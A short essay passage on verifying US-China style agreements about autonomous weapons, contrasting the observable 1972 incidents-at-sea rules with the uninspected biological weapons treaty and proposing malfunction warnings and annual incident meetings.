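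Critics of such agreements point out that neither side can check whether the other is complying. An inspector can count missiles, but cannot easily tell whether an officer examined a target or just pressed a button. Two agreements from 1972 suggest that this matters less when each side can observe the other's conduct. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules to prevent dangerous encounters between their warships, which worked fairly well because each navy could see what the other was doing and complain about it at regular meetings. That year the Soviet Union also signed a treaty banning biological weapons, which had no system of inspections, but secretly expanded its programme.

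A promise to involve humans in targeting is more like the treaty on biological weapons, because the important actions happen out of sight. The two governments might do better to start with events that both can observe. For example, they could agree to warn each other quickly if an autonomous ship or aircraft malfunctions near the other's forces, and to meet every year to discuss such incidents. This could stop a software fault from starting a war, though it would not force either side to test more.
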